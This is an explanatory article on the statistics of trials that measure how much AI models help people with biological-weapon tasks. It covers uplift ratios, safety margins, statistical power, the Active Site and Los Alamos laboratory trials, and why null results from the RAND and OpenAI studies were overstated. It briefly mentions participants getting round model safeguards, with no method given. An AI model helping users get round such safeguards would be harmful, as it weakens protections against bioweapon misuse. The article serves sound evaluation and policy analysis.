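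The two measures diverged in one of Anthropic's later trials, reported in November 2025. Biologists with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, a task related to Anthropic's higher threshold for help to state programmes. Those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the control group's score. In the earlier trial of Opus 4, the score was 0.498 and the ratio 1.82. Dividing each score by its ratio gives control scores of about 0.34 in the later trial and 0.27 in the earlier one. The ratio therefore rose only slightly between the two models, while the absolute gain rose by nearly half, from about 0.22 to 0.33.

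Part of the explanation is that participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and the extra days raised the control group's score. Anthropic rightly compared each model with its own control group, but a higher control score leaves less room for a high ratio. That mattered because Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign, and Opus 4.5 fell short of that by about one percentage point of score.

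Absolute differences also have a weakness, because they shrink outside the trial if most attackers can't get the equipment the trial supplied, while the ratio can stay the same. Evaluators can reasonably use the ratio to estimate how real attackers' chances would change, then convert that change into extra successes and deaths to decide whether it is tolerable.

That procedure works when the trial measures a success rate. Anthropic's planning trial measured partial credit, and a plan that scores 63% does not have a 63% chance of working. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has three essential steps and that the score is the chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all three right is then 0.25³, or 1.6%, for the control group and 0.63³, or 25%, with Opus 4. A 2.5-fold increase in the score would therefore mean a 16-fold increase in the success rate.

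The planning trial's evidence on complete plans was more reassuring. Anthropic reported that every participant's plan contained critical failures, so apparently no group produced a workable plan. The average score suggests substantial uplift, but the count of workable plans can't show any. A company should decide which measure the margin applies to before it sees the results for either.

### Where Anthropic's figures came from

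Anthropic said in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that its threat analysis had produced thresholds of 2.8 and 5 for a "real-world" uplift trial. It applied similar thresholds to its written trials. It called this conservative because written trials leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and an attacker's persistence, so they should overstate success in practice.

This argument is sound if the missing steps dilute the model's help. It is weaker if the scoring method hides some of that help, as in the three-step example, or if the ceiling keeps the ratio low. A ratio of 5 was impossible in the written trial but could occur in a real-world trial, where novices without AI might succeed less than 1% of the time.

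Anthropic also wrote that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift" and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. It did not publish the number of attackers, their chance of success, the expected deaths or the added risk it considered tolerable. In a footnote to a later article, Anthropic said its staff debate the size of the risk and even whether they can estimate it meaningfully.

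Under the formula above, if the number of attempts and the deaths per success stay the same, a threshold ratio of 2.8 means accepting added harm equal to 1.8 times the existing harm, and a ratio of 5 means accepting added harm equal to four times the existing harm. With Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year, and the same ratio for every kind of attacker, the two ratios would mean 3,600 and 8,000 extra expected deaths a year. Anthropic may have used a much lower baseline, which would make the same ratios far less alarming, so outsiders can't tell whether 2.8 was strict or lenient.

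Anthropic says it withholds some material because certain thresholds and results on these weapons are sensitive, and that it shares the complete assessment with its external testing partners. There is a good case for keeping the grading rubric secret, since a list of the steps that matter and the usual mistakes could help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept this argument but point out that companies also leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores. Publishing the number of added deaths a company would tolerate wouldn't help anyone make a weapon either, though it would be embarrassing.

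Even so, Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear risk thresholds for any of their individual biological evaluations.

### Other published markers

In an earlier study, its 2024 trial of GPT-4, OpenAI had graders mark people's answers to biological research questions out of 10, and took 8 out of 10 for accuracy as a possible threshold for concern. This threshold applies to the quality of the answers, regardless of how well the control group does. A model could raise the average score from 2 to 7, a large uplift, and still fall below the threshold, while a group using only the internet could reach it by scoring 8. OpenAI wrote at the time that turning such results into "a meaningfully calibrated threshold for risk turns out to be difficult".

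Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio of 5 as an example to explain how to plan the size of a study. They don't derive it from any estimate of attackers or deaths, so a company that adopted it as a margin would need its own justification.

One marker in Righetti's scenario does come with a derivation. It is a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work within three months. The second part of the scenario is a planning test, in which graduates with AI would have to average a score of 7 out of 9 from a panel of national security judges. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

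These markers apply to different tasks, so the comparison below is only arithmetic. It gives the score or success rate that people with the model would need to reach each marker if the control group were at 1% or 25%.

| Marker | Control group at 1% | Control group at 25% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, expert trial: ratio of 2 | 2% | 50% |
| Anthropic, novice trial: ratio of 2.8 | 2.8% | 70% |
| Anthropic, novice trial: ratio of 5 | 5% | 125% |
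| Vaccaro and colleagues: ratio of 5 | 5% | 125% |
| Righetti: gain of 10 points | 11% | 35% |
| OpenAI: 8 out of 10 | 80% | 80% |

A gain of 10 points is a more lenient test than a ratio of 5 at the low baseline, but it is the strictest test in the table at the high baseline. A threshold taken from another study can therefore be much stricter or more lenient than intended.

Company policies mostly define their thresholds without numbers. Anthropic's threshold for novices depends on whether a model can "significantly" help them, and OpenAI's refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance", or help beyond what people could get without the model. Companies often state their conclusions without numbers too. For Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, Anthropic said it treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not with new ones.

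A policy can keep the broad word "meaningful" and still require a number for each trial. Otherwise the company can decide what the word means after it has seen the result. The argument for leaving the policy in words is that companies weigh test scores, expert opinion and trials together, and a single ratio from a weak stand-in task could give a false impression of precision. Broad wording also suits expert review. When Deloitte's specialists probed Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for three days, Anthropic sensibly asked them for a detailed report on whether release without stronger safeguards would "meaningfully increase risk", with no fixed threshold.

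The margin should also relate to a specific route to harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends asking how a model's performance changes a credible threat pathway, given what each kind of attacker can already do. A model with a given score might help an expert finish a project but leave a novice many steps short, so the two need separate margins.

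### Safety margins in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a "safety margin" in that decision.

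The code uses the term for a buffer between the risk a company has estimated and the most it would accept. The buffer has to suit the risk. It also has to allow for changes in the source of the risk (such as a model that becomes more capable after testing), weaknesses in the assessment (such as poor elicitation), and the chance that someone gets round the safeguards.

In the invented example, the largest acceptable ratio was 3. If weak elicitation halves the measured gain, a true ratio of 3 shows up as 2 in the trial, so the company should set its limit for the measured ratio at 2. If it also expects better tools to increase the gain by half in the year after release, the limit falls to about 1.67, because 1 + 0.67 × 2 × 1.5 is about 3.

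Under the code, companies choose, and must justify, both the size of their safety margin and the level of risk they accept. A company that reports a ratio just under its limit, with no allowance for weak elicitation or later improvements, has not applied a safety margin in the code's sense, even if the limit was carefully calculated.

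## Working out the smallest effect a study can detect

A margin is of little use if the trial is too small to detect an uplift of that size. A company worried about a doubling of the success rate learns little from a trial that would probably miss anything short of a tripling. Researchers can check for this before recruiting anyone by calculating the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance (usually 80%) of finding.

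### The formula

For a trial that compares the average scores of two equal groups, the formula is

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × SD × √(2/n).

Here n is the number of people in each group, and SD is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much scores vary within a group. Multiplying SD by √(2/n) gives the standard error of the difference between the two averages.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Under the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a difference in either direction, an observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all trials would miss significance, because chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. For 80% of trials to reach significance, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

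With 25 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × √(2/25), or 0.79 standard deviations. With 10 in each group, it is 1.25. Suppose the control group averages 25% on a planning task, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| People in each group | Minimum detectable effect | Average score needed with the model | Uplift ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.25 SD | 50% | 2.0 |
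| 25 | 0.79 SD | 41% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.40 SD | 33% | 1.3 |
| 500 | 0.18 SD | 29% | 1.1 |

Because of the square root, halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many people. The formula works well for large groups. *Power analysis*, a textbook chapter, uses statistical software for 500 people in each group and gets the same answer, 0.177. For very small groups, the formula slightly underestimates the minimum detectable effect, which an exact calculation puts at about 1.32 for 10 people in each group.

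*Power Calculations*, Jakiela's lecture slides for economics students, gives a more general version that covers groups of unequal size. A trial of a given size can detect the smallest effects when the groups are equal. With 200 people, it can detect an effect as small as 0.40 standard deviations if 100 of them get the model, but no smaller than 0.46 if 50 do.

An estimate can be smaller than the minimum detectable effect and still be statistically significant. *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, a guide from MDRC, which evaluates social programmes, explains that an estimate only has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, while the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. An estimate about 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect is therefore enough. With 25 people in each group, the threshold for significance is 0.55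 standard deviations.

However, significant results from small trials tend to exaggerate the true effect. If the true effect were 0.4 standard deviations, a trial with 25 people in each group would find a significant difference only about 29% of the time. Any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 0.55, more than a third too high.

When the outcome is pass or fail, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. For pass rates between 30% and 70% it is about 0.5, so a World Bank blog on evaluation shortens the formula to 2.8/√N, where N is the total number of people. A trial with 100 people could then detect a difference of 28 percentage points. The shortcut fails when very few people pass, as happened in the largest laboratory uplift trial published by early 2026.

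### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran this trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They came to a laboratory in Massachusetts four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

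The first group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, and only four of its members later reported using them occasionally.

Participants worked alone on five tasks in a well-equipped laboratory, without instructions on how to do them. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, formed the core sequence. The researchers chose success at all three as their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

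| Task | With models | Internet only | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

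Only four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The p-value was as high as 0.759 because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looked only for better performance in the group with models, and that group did slightly worse.

The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. Cell culture came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and people with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, against 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This is suggestive evidence of uplift, but the researchers didn't adjust for the higher chance of a false positive when testing several tasks, and leaving out people who dropped out can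 unbalance the two groups.

The researchers also divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. For every step except the last one in molecular cloning, a larger share of the group with models reached it than of the group without. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a group that gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead. The researchers therefore separately analyzed the furthest step each person reached, and estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

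After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They predicted an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind that the participants had not attempted, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.) For completing the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Whether these upper limits are reassuring depends on the margin.

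### How the trial lost its power

The researchers had expected the tasks to be much easier. Using simulations based on pilot work, they predicted that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. If those rates had been right, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power.

| Core task | Internet only: expected | Internet only: actual | With models: expected | With models: actual |
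|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The control group did about as well as expected in cell culture but far worse in the other two tasks. Since participants had to succeed at all three, the low rates compounded.

Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. In the companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted results of 12% without models and 27% with them. Even if they had been right, the trial's power would have been only about 75%.

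The researchers used the control group's observed success rate of 6.6% to calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17.5% with models.

The same approach gives the rate needed for 80% power. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires only 1.645 standard errors, so the multiplier falls from 2.80 to about 2.49. If the true success rate with models were 20%, the standard error of the difference would be

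√(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.20 × 0.80/77) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.49 gives 13.4 points, which is the gap between 6.6% and 20%. So a trial designed to detect roughly a doubling could reliably detect only a threefold rise.

As MDRC's explanation implies, a smaller observed rise could still have been statistically significant. With five successes in the control group, 13 among the 77 people with models, or 17%, would have been enough. The trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold rise, to 33%. Being able to detect a rise of that size matters because respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's study associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

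When success is rare, a trial is less able to detect an effect, because its power depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. A group expected to have five successes will often have three or seven by chance, and, as Active Site wrote, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". The table gives the approximate number of people a trial needs to detect a doubling of the success rate, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test.

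| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 |

This problem applies only to ratios. A pass-or-fail outcome varies most when half the people pass, so a given difference in percentage points is easier to detect when success is rare. If half of Active Site's control group had completed the core sequence, the smallest rise the trial could detect would have been about 20 points, compared with 13 points at the actual rate. But a rise from 50% to 70% is a ratio of only 1.4, while a rise from 6.6% to 20% is a ratio of 3. Evaluators who state their margin as a ratio therefore need a task that a fair share of the control group can complete, but not so many that the group with AI access has little room to do better.

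### Making a trial more sensitive

A pilot can show that a task is too hard before the main trial begins. It requires only people working without the model, but a good number of them. If the true success rate is 6.6%, there is about a 50% chance that ten people all fail. If the rate is 18.8%, the chance is still about 12%, so researchers could not tell from ten failures which rate to plan for. Two successes among 40 people would give a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 17%, which is just narrow enough to rule out 18.8%. A pilot of that size is a major expense for an eight-week task.

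The Active Site researchers recommend larger pilots or longer trials that give participants more time to finish. Longer trials also make participants more like a patient attacker, but researchers have to pay them for longer and more of them may drop out.

Researchers could also recruit more participants. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with a two-sided test would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

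Researchers can also reduce the variation between participants. J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, points out that power rises when the outcome varies less in the population. Recruiting people with similar backgrounds would therefore help, but the result would apply to a narrower group.

Scoring participants on a scale instead of pass or fail gives some information about all of them, including those who don't finish. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind on a harmless task. Participants spent eight hours making an AI training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The researchers measured how fast the program ran, so they could compare the groups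 without requiring anyone to finish a fixed task.

However, an intermediate score may have little to do with the final harm, and researchers can also score the steps wrongly. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe an example that they and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND found when they rechecked Active Site's records. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing the right materials for molecular cloning. Many had requested several items, only some of which were correct. Their notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method.

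Twelve people with models completed the cloning task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. Bad advice from the models was therefore a larger obstacle than the original count implied, and clumsy laboratory work was possibly a smaller one. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and think future trials could find more uplift. Researchers planning a new trial shouldn't assume the effect will be as small as it was in 2025.

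Repeated measures, which means giving each person several tasks and averaging the scores, reduces the effect of luck. If scores on any two tasks correlate at r, averaging k tasks multiplies the standard deviation by √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k). With five tasks and a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation falls by 28%, and the minimum detectable effect for 25 people in each group drops from 0.79 to 0.57. Each further task helps less, because averaging can't remove lasting differences between people.

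A crossover design deals with those differences by comparing each person with themselves. If each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover study of 25 people can detect an effect as small as 0.56, whereas a study of 50 people in separate groups can detect no effect smaller than 0.79. But the design suits written questions much better than laboratory skills, which people can't unlearn between tasks.

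Repeated scoring partly explains why Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with 57 people, while Active Site did not with 153. Zhang and colleagues combined answers from eight sets of computer-based tasks, while Active Site's main result was based on nine successes. The effect was probably also larger on the computer-based tasks, so statistical power doesn't fully explain the difference between the two findings.

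*Pooled analysis.* Active Site made its estimate more precise by combining tasks. For the core sequence, pooling narrowed the interval from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35, which is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale. Without pooling, that improvement would have taken nearly four times as many participants. Pooling relies on the assumption that the model's effects on different tasks are related, so a good result in cell culture raises the estimate for cloning. That assumption is reasonable for similar laboratory skills, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it less convincing than one specified beforehand.

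Researchers can also pool separate trials if each one reports enough detail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends publishing averages, standard deviations and group sizes in a consistent form and sharing individual participants' data.

The same guidelines advise researchers without earlier evidence to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and to require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about what AI does. Detecting an effect of 0.4 requires about 98 people in each group at the usual 5% level and 167 at the 0.005 level. An effect of 0.3 requires 175 and 296. Testing whether the model helps one kind of person more than another requires roughly four times as many people.

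The stricter 0.005 level reduces the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. When a company wants to show its model is safe, missing a real effect is the more dangerous mistake. Using the stricter level without enlarging the sample makes that mistake more likely, and so makes "no significant difference" easier to obtain. With 25 people in each group, the stricter level raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.79 to 1.03. The guidelines do call for a sample large enough for this level, and they suggest an equivalence test when researchers expect little or no effect.

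### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power at all. They had run a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where they asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

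On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three of the four and two of the three. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't measure what either group could have done without that help.

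With five people in each group, the study was unlikely to detect even a large effect. A two-sided test finds a significant difference only if successes split five to one, four to none, or more unevenly. If the model tripled the true success rate from 20% to 60%, only about one such study in seven would produce a significant result.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that this is a reason to change the purpose of the research. They write that formal tests don't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to watch closely, record each mistake, and describe how a model changes what people do. They also recommend dividing the procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.

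Their observations revealed two problems that a p-value would not have shown. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. People who used o1 said that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers also suggest, as a possible safeguard, that models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biology equipment.

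Researchers have good reason to use description when they want to know how a model helps or where a safeguard might work. Description also suits a pilot, which is too small to measure much. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues studied Active Site's records and found reasons for the low success rate that could not be seen in the totals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends recordings, chat logs and interviews, but as a complement to numerical results.

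The argument based on differences between people is less convincing. The standard deviation in the formula measures these differences. They are a reason to recruit more participants, and random assignment keeps them from systematically favouring either group.

The Los Alamos researchers' advice on sample size has a similar problem. They suggest dividing 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up on the model after a failure. If that probability is 1%, they recommend at least 100 people in the group with the model, so that researchers can catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people would have only a 63% chance of producing even one such success, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people. Researchers would also need a comparable control group to tell whether the model was responsible.

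They also advise choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, which leaves plenty of room for uplift. This works if the model's effect is large. If the effect is modest, both groups will have very few successes, as in the Active Site trial, where even four successes to none would have given a one-sided p-value of about 0.06.

Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that the use of uplift studies "is not currently a 'go/no-go' situation". But seven months earlier, Anthropic had used its planning trial to help decide whether Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. A company making that kind of decision has to judge whether the uplift is below its margin, and even a detailed description of participants' mistakes doesn't provide an estimate to compare with the margin. The Los Alamos researchers accept that larger studies are more informative, and propose that a consortium run one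 or more large laboratory trials, find out exactly where models help, and turn those findings into cheaper tests for later models.

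## Why no significant difference does not mean no difference

A trial with five or ten people in each group will usually find no significant difference, whether or not the model helps. It is a mistake to take that result as evidence that the model doesn't help. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true effect were zero. Researchers reject the assumption of zero effect when the data would be surprising enough. Otherwise they have only failed to reject it, and the same data might be just as unsurprising if the model doubled people's success rate. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in favour of it.

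The classic statement of the problem comes from medical statistics. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to doctors calling a trial "negative" when it had found no significant difference. One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. A calculation had shown that it needed 1,800 patients, but the researchers recruited 100, which left them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in the cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

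Streptokinase, a drug given after heart attacks, is another example. Researchers combined 24 trials of drugs of this type and found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Only five of the trials had found a significant effect on their own, so doctors were slow to appreciate the drug's value.

In that case the error deprived patients of a benefit, whereas the same error about a dangerous model would expose the public to harm. Altman and Bland accepted that doctors should usually wait for positive evidence before adopting a treatment, but they questioned whether a lack of evidence could justify inaction on a threat to public health. The threats they listed included the possible spread of mad cow disease from cattle. Seven months after their paper was published, the British government announced that the disease had probably infected people.

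Researchers still make this mistake despite decades of warnings. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimated that 76% to 85% of psychology articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. That count includes even soft phrases such as "the groups were similar", but over half of the articles claimed that the effect was absent from the whole population under study. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect was real and the study had missed it. None of the 599 stated the smallest effect that would have mattered.

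### When a null result is real evidence

A null result can still be good evidence that an effect is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the study was to find the effect if it existed, and Bayes' rule lets us calculate it.

Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two possibilities: the model has no effect, or it has an effect of a particular size. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a null result if the effect is real, divided by the chance of a null result if it isn't. The first of these is 1 minus the power. The second is 1 minus the false-positive rate, which is 95% for the usual test. With 80% power, the ratio is

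0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21,

and with 20% power it is

0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84.

Under Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies their prior odds of an effect by this ratio. An evaluator who thought an effect was as likely as no effect starts with odds of 1. After a null result from the study with 80% power, the odds are 0.21, which is a 17% probability of an effect. After a null result from the study with 20% power, the probability is 46%, barely changed from the initial 50%.

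| Power | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Probability of the effect, if 50% before | If 80% before |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.00 | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 46% | 77% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% | 68% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 17% |

The top row is the trial of treatments for bleeding veins. It was equally likely to produce a null result whether or not the worthwhile difference existed, so the null result was no evidence either way. The second row is only slightly better. It would take nine independent null results from studies with 20% power to provide as much evidence as one from a study with 80% power.

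The table also shows that an evaluator who had good reason to expect an effect would still be unsure after a null result, even from a well-powered study. If they initially put the probability of an effect at 80%, a null result from a study with 80% power lowers it only to close to 50%.

Power always refers to an effect of a certain size, so the same null result can be strong evidence against a large uplift and weak evidence against a smaller one. Active Site's laboratory trial had about 73% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 17.5%, and about 36% power to detect a rise to 12%. The likelihood ratios are 0.28 and 0.67. The trial therefore gives decent evidence against the larger rise and very little against the smaller, which would still be close to a doubling. (The trial was useful in another way too. METR credits it with helping to establish how much novices can do, which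 had been a major point of disagreement.)

These ratios depend only on whether the result was significant, which leaves out much of what a study found. In a study with 80% power, the effect of interest is 2.8 standard errors above zero. An estimate of 1.9 standard errors is not significant, but it is closer to 2.8 than to zero and favours the effect over no effect by about four to one. An estimate of exactly zero counts against the effect by about fifty to one. A company could describe either result as "no significant difference". Readers need the estimate and its confidence interval to tell the two apart, and an equivalence test, the subject of the next section, makes the comparison formal.

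### RAND's attack-planning exercise

Two studies published within a week of each other in January 2024 shaped much of the early debate about AI and biological weapons. Both tested models from 2023, which are now obsolete, and found no significant difference.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 15 teams of three played malicious groups and planned biological attacks in one of four scenarios. They had seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours per person. The main comparison covered 12 teams. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed models. Eight specialists rated the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and RAND combined the two ratings into a single score.

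The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with models averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 points was not significant (p = 0.64), and none of the 15 plans counted as satisfactory.

A rough calculation from the published team scores gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.2 to 0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. But an observed difference must be about that large to be significant, so the exercise would have missed a true gain of one point about half the time. For 80% power, the true gain would have had to be about 1.4 points.

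The finding of no significant difference was weak evidence on its own, but the estimate makes it stronger. If the models had truly raised the average plan's score by a whole point, an estimate as low as −0.22 would have occurred only about 1% of the time. The exercise is therefore reasonable evidence that these two models, used in this way, did not improve the average plan by that much.

The larger problem is that Mouton and colleagues tested only models with safeguards. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searching. The null result may therefore reflect the refusals as much as any lack of knowledge in the models.

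When RAND saw that teams were struggling to get useful help, it added a team highly experienced with language models and skilled at getting round safeguards. Its members had no background in biology or military operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 and almost double the 2.81 average of the two ordinary teams that had models in the same scenario.

This result is poor evidence that the main comparison missed a real uplift. The team started late, and only four specialists scored its plan. They also skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND concluded from the chat logs and interviews that the team succeeded mainly because it read scientific papers carefully. Most importantly, no similar team worked without a model, so nobody knows what these people would have scored with the internet alone.

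The two teams that knew little about either biology or language models also had no matching control group. They came last and third from last, but we can't tell from their scores whether a model helped them. The exercise therefore provides almost no evidence about uplift for novices, the group that most worries AI companies. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between teams caused more of the variation in scores than access to a model did. With only four teams in the control group, one unusual team could change the result a lot.

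### How RAND described the result

Near the end of the report, Mouton and colleagues correctly write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But in the list of key findings they also write that planning an attack "currently lies beyond" what the models can assist with, and that some troubling answers from the models mostly repeated public information, "suggesting that LLMs do not substantially increase the risks". So they already move from finding no difference to concluding that there is none within the report itself.

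RAND dropped most of the report's caution when publicizing it. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the conclusion released with the report, that language models "do not increase the risk" of terrorists or similar groups attacking with biological weapons. Walsh calls this a possible overstatement because RAND had studied only planning. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a RAND newsletter, went further and said that the models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", which no comparison of 12 teams could establish.

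According to a catalogue summary of the report, using the models "did not measurably change the risk". This wording is better because "measurably" reminds readers that the finding depends on what the study could measure. But RAND measured the quality of written plans, and the risk of an attack also depends on who tries, what they can obtain and whether they can do the laboratory work.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

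OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared six days after RAND's newsletter. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of the biologists and half of the students could use only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. Everyone answered five written research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The human graders did not know who had used the model.

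| | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 (out of 10) | Gain in completeness (out of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was significant. OpenAI summed up the study by saying that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

The problem is the words "at most", which describe the top of the range of plausible values. A gain of 0.88 is the study's best estimate and lies near the middle of that range. OpenAI also warned that 100 participants allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". If that is right, the failure to detect an effect can't show that the effect was mild, because the study could also have missed a moderate or fairly large one.

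Other features of the study could have hidden some of the uplift. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, but the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get past its safeguards. A text search found refusals or errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. This may partly explain the students' smaller gain. Neither version could browse the web or run code.

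The grading probably made the study less sensitive too. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones in that part of the answer. As Walsh points out, someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong.

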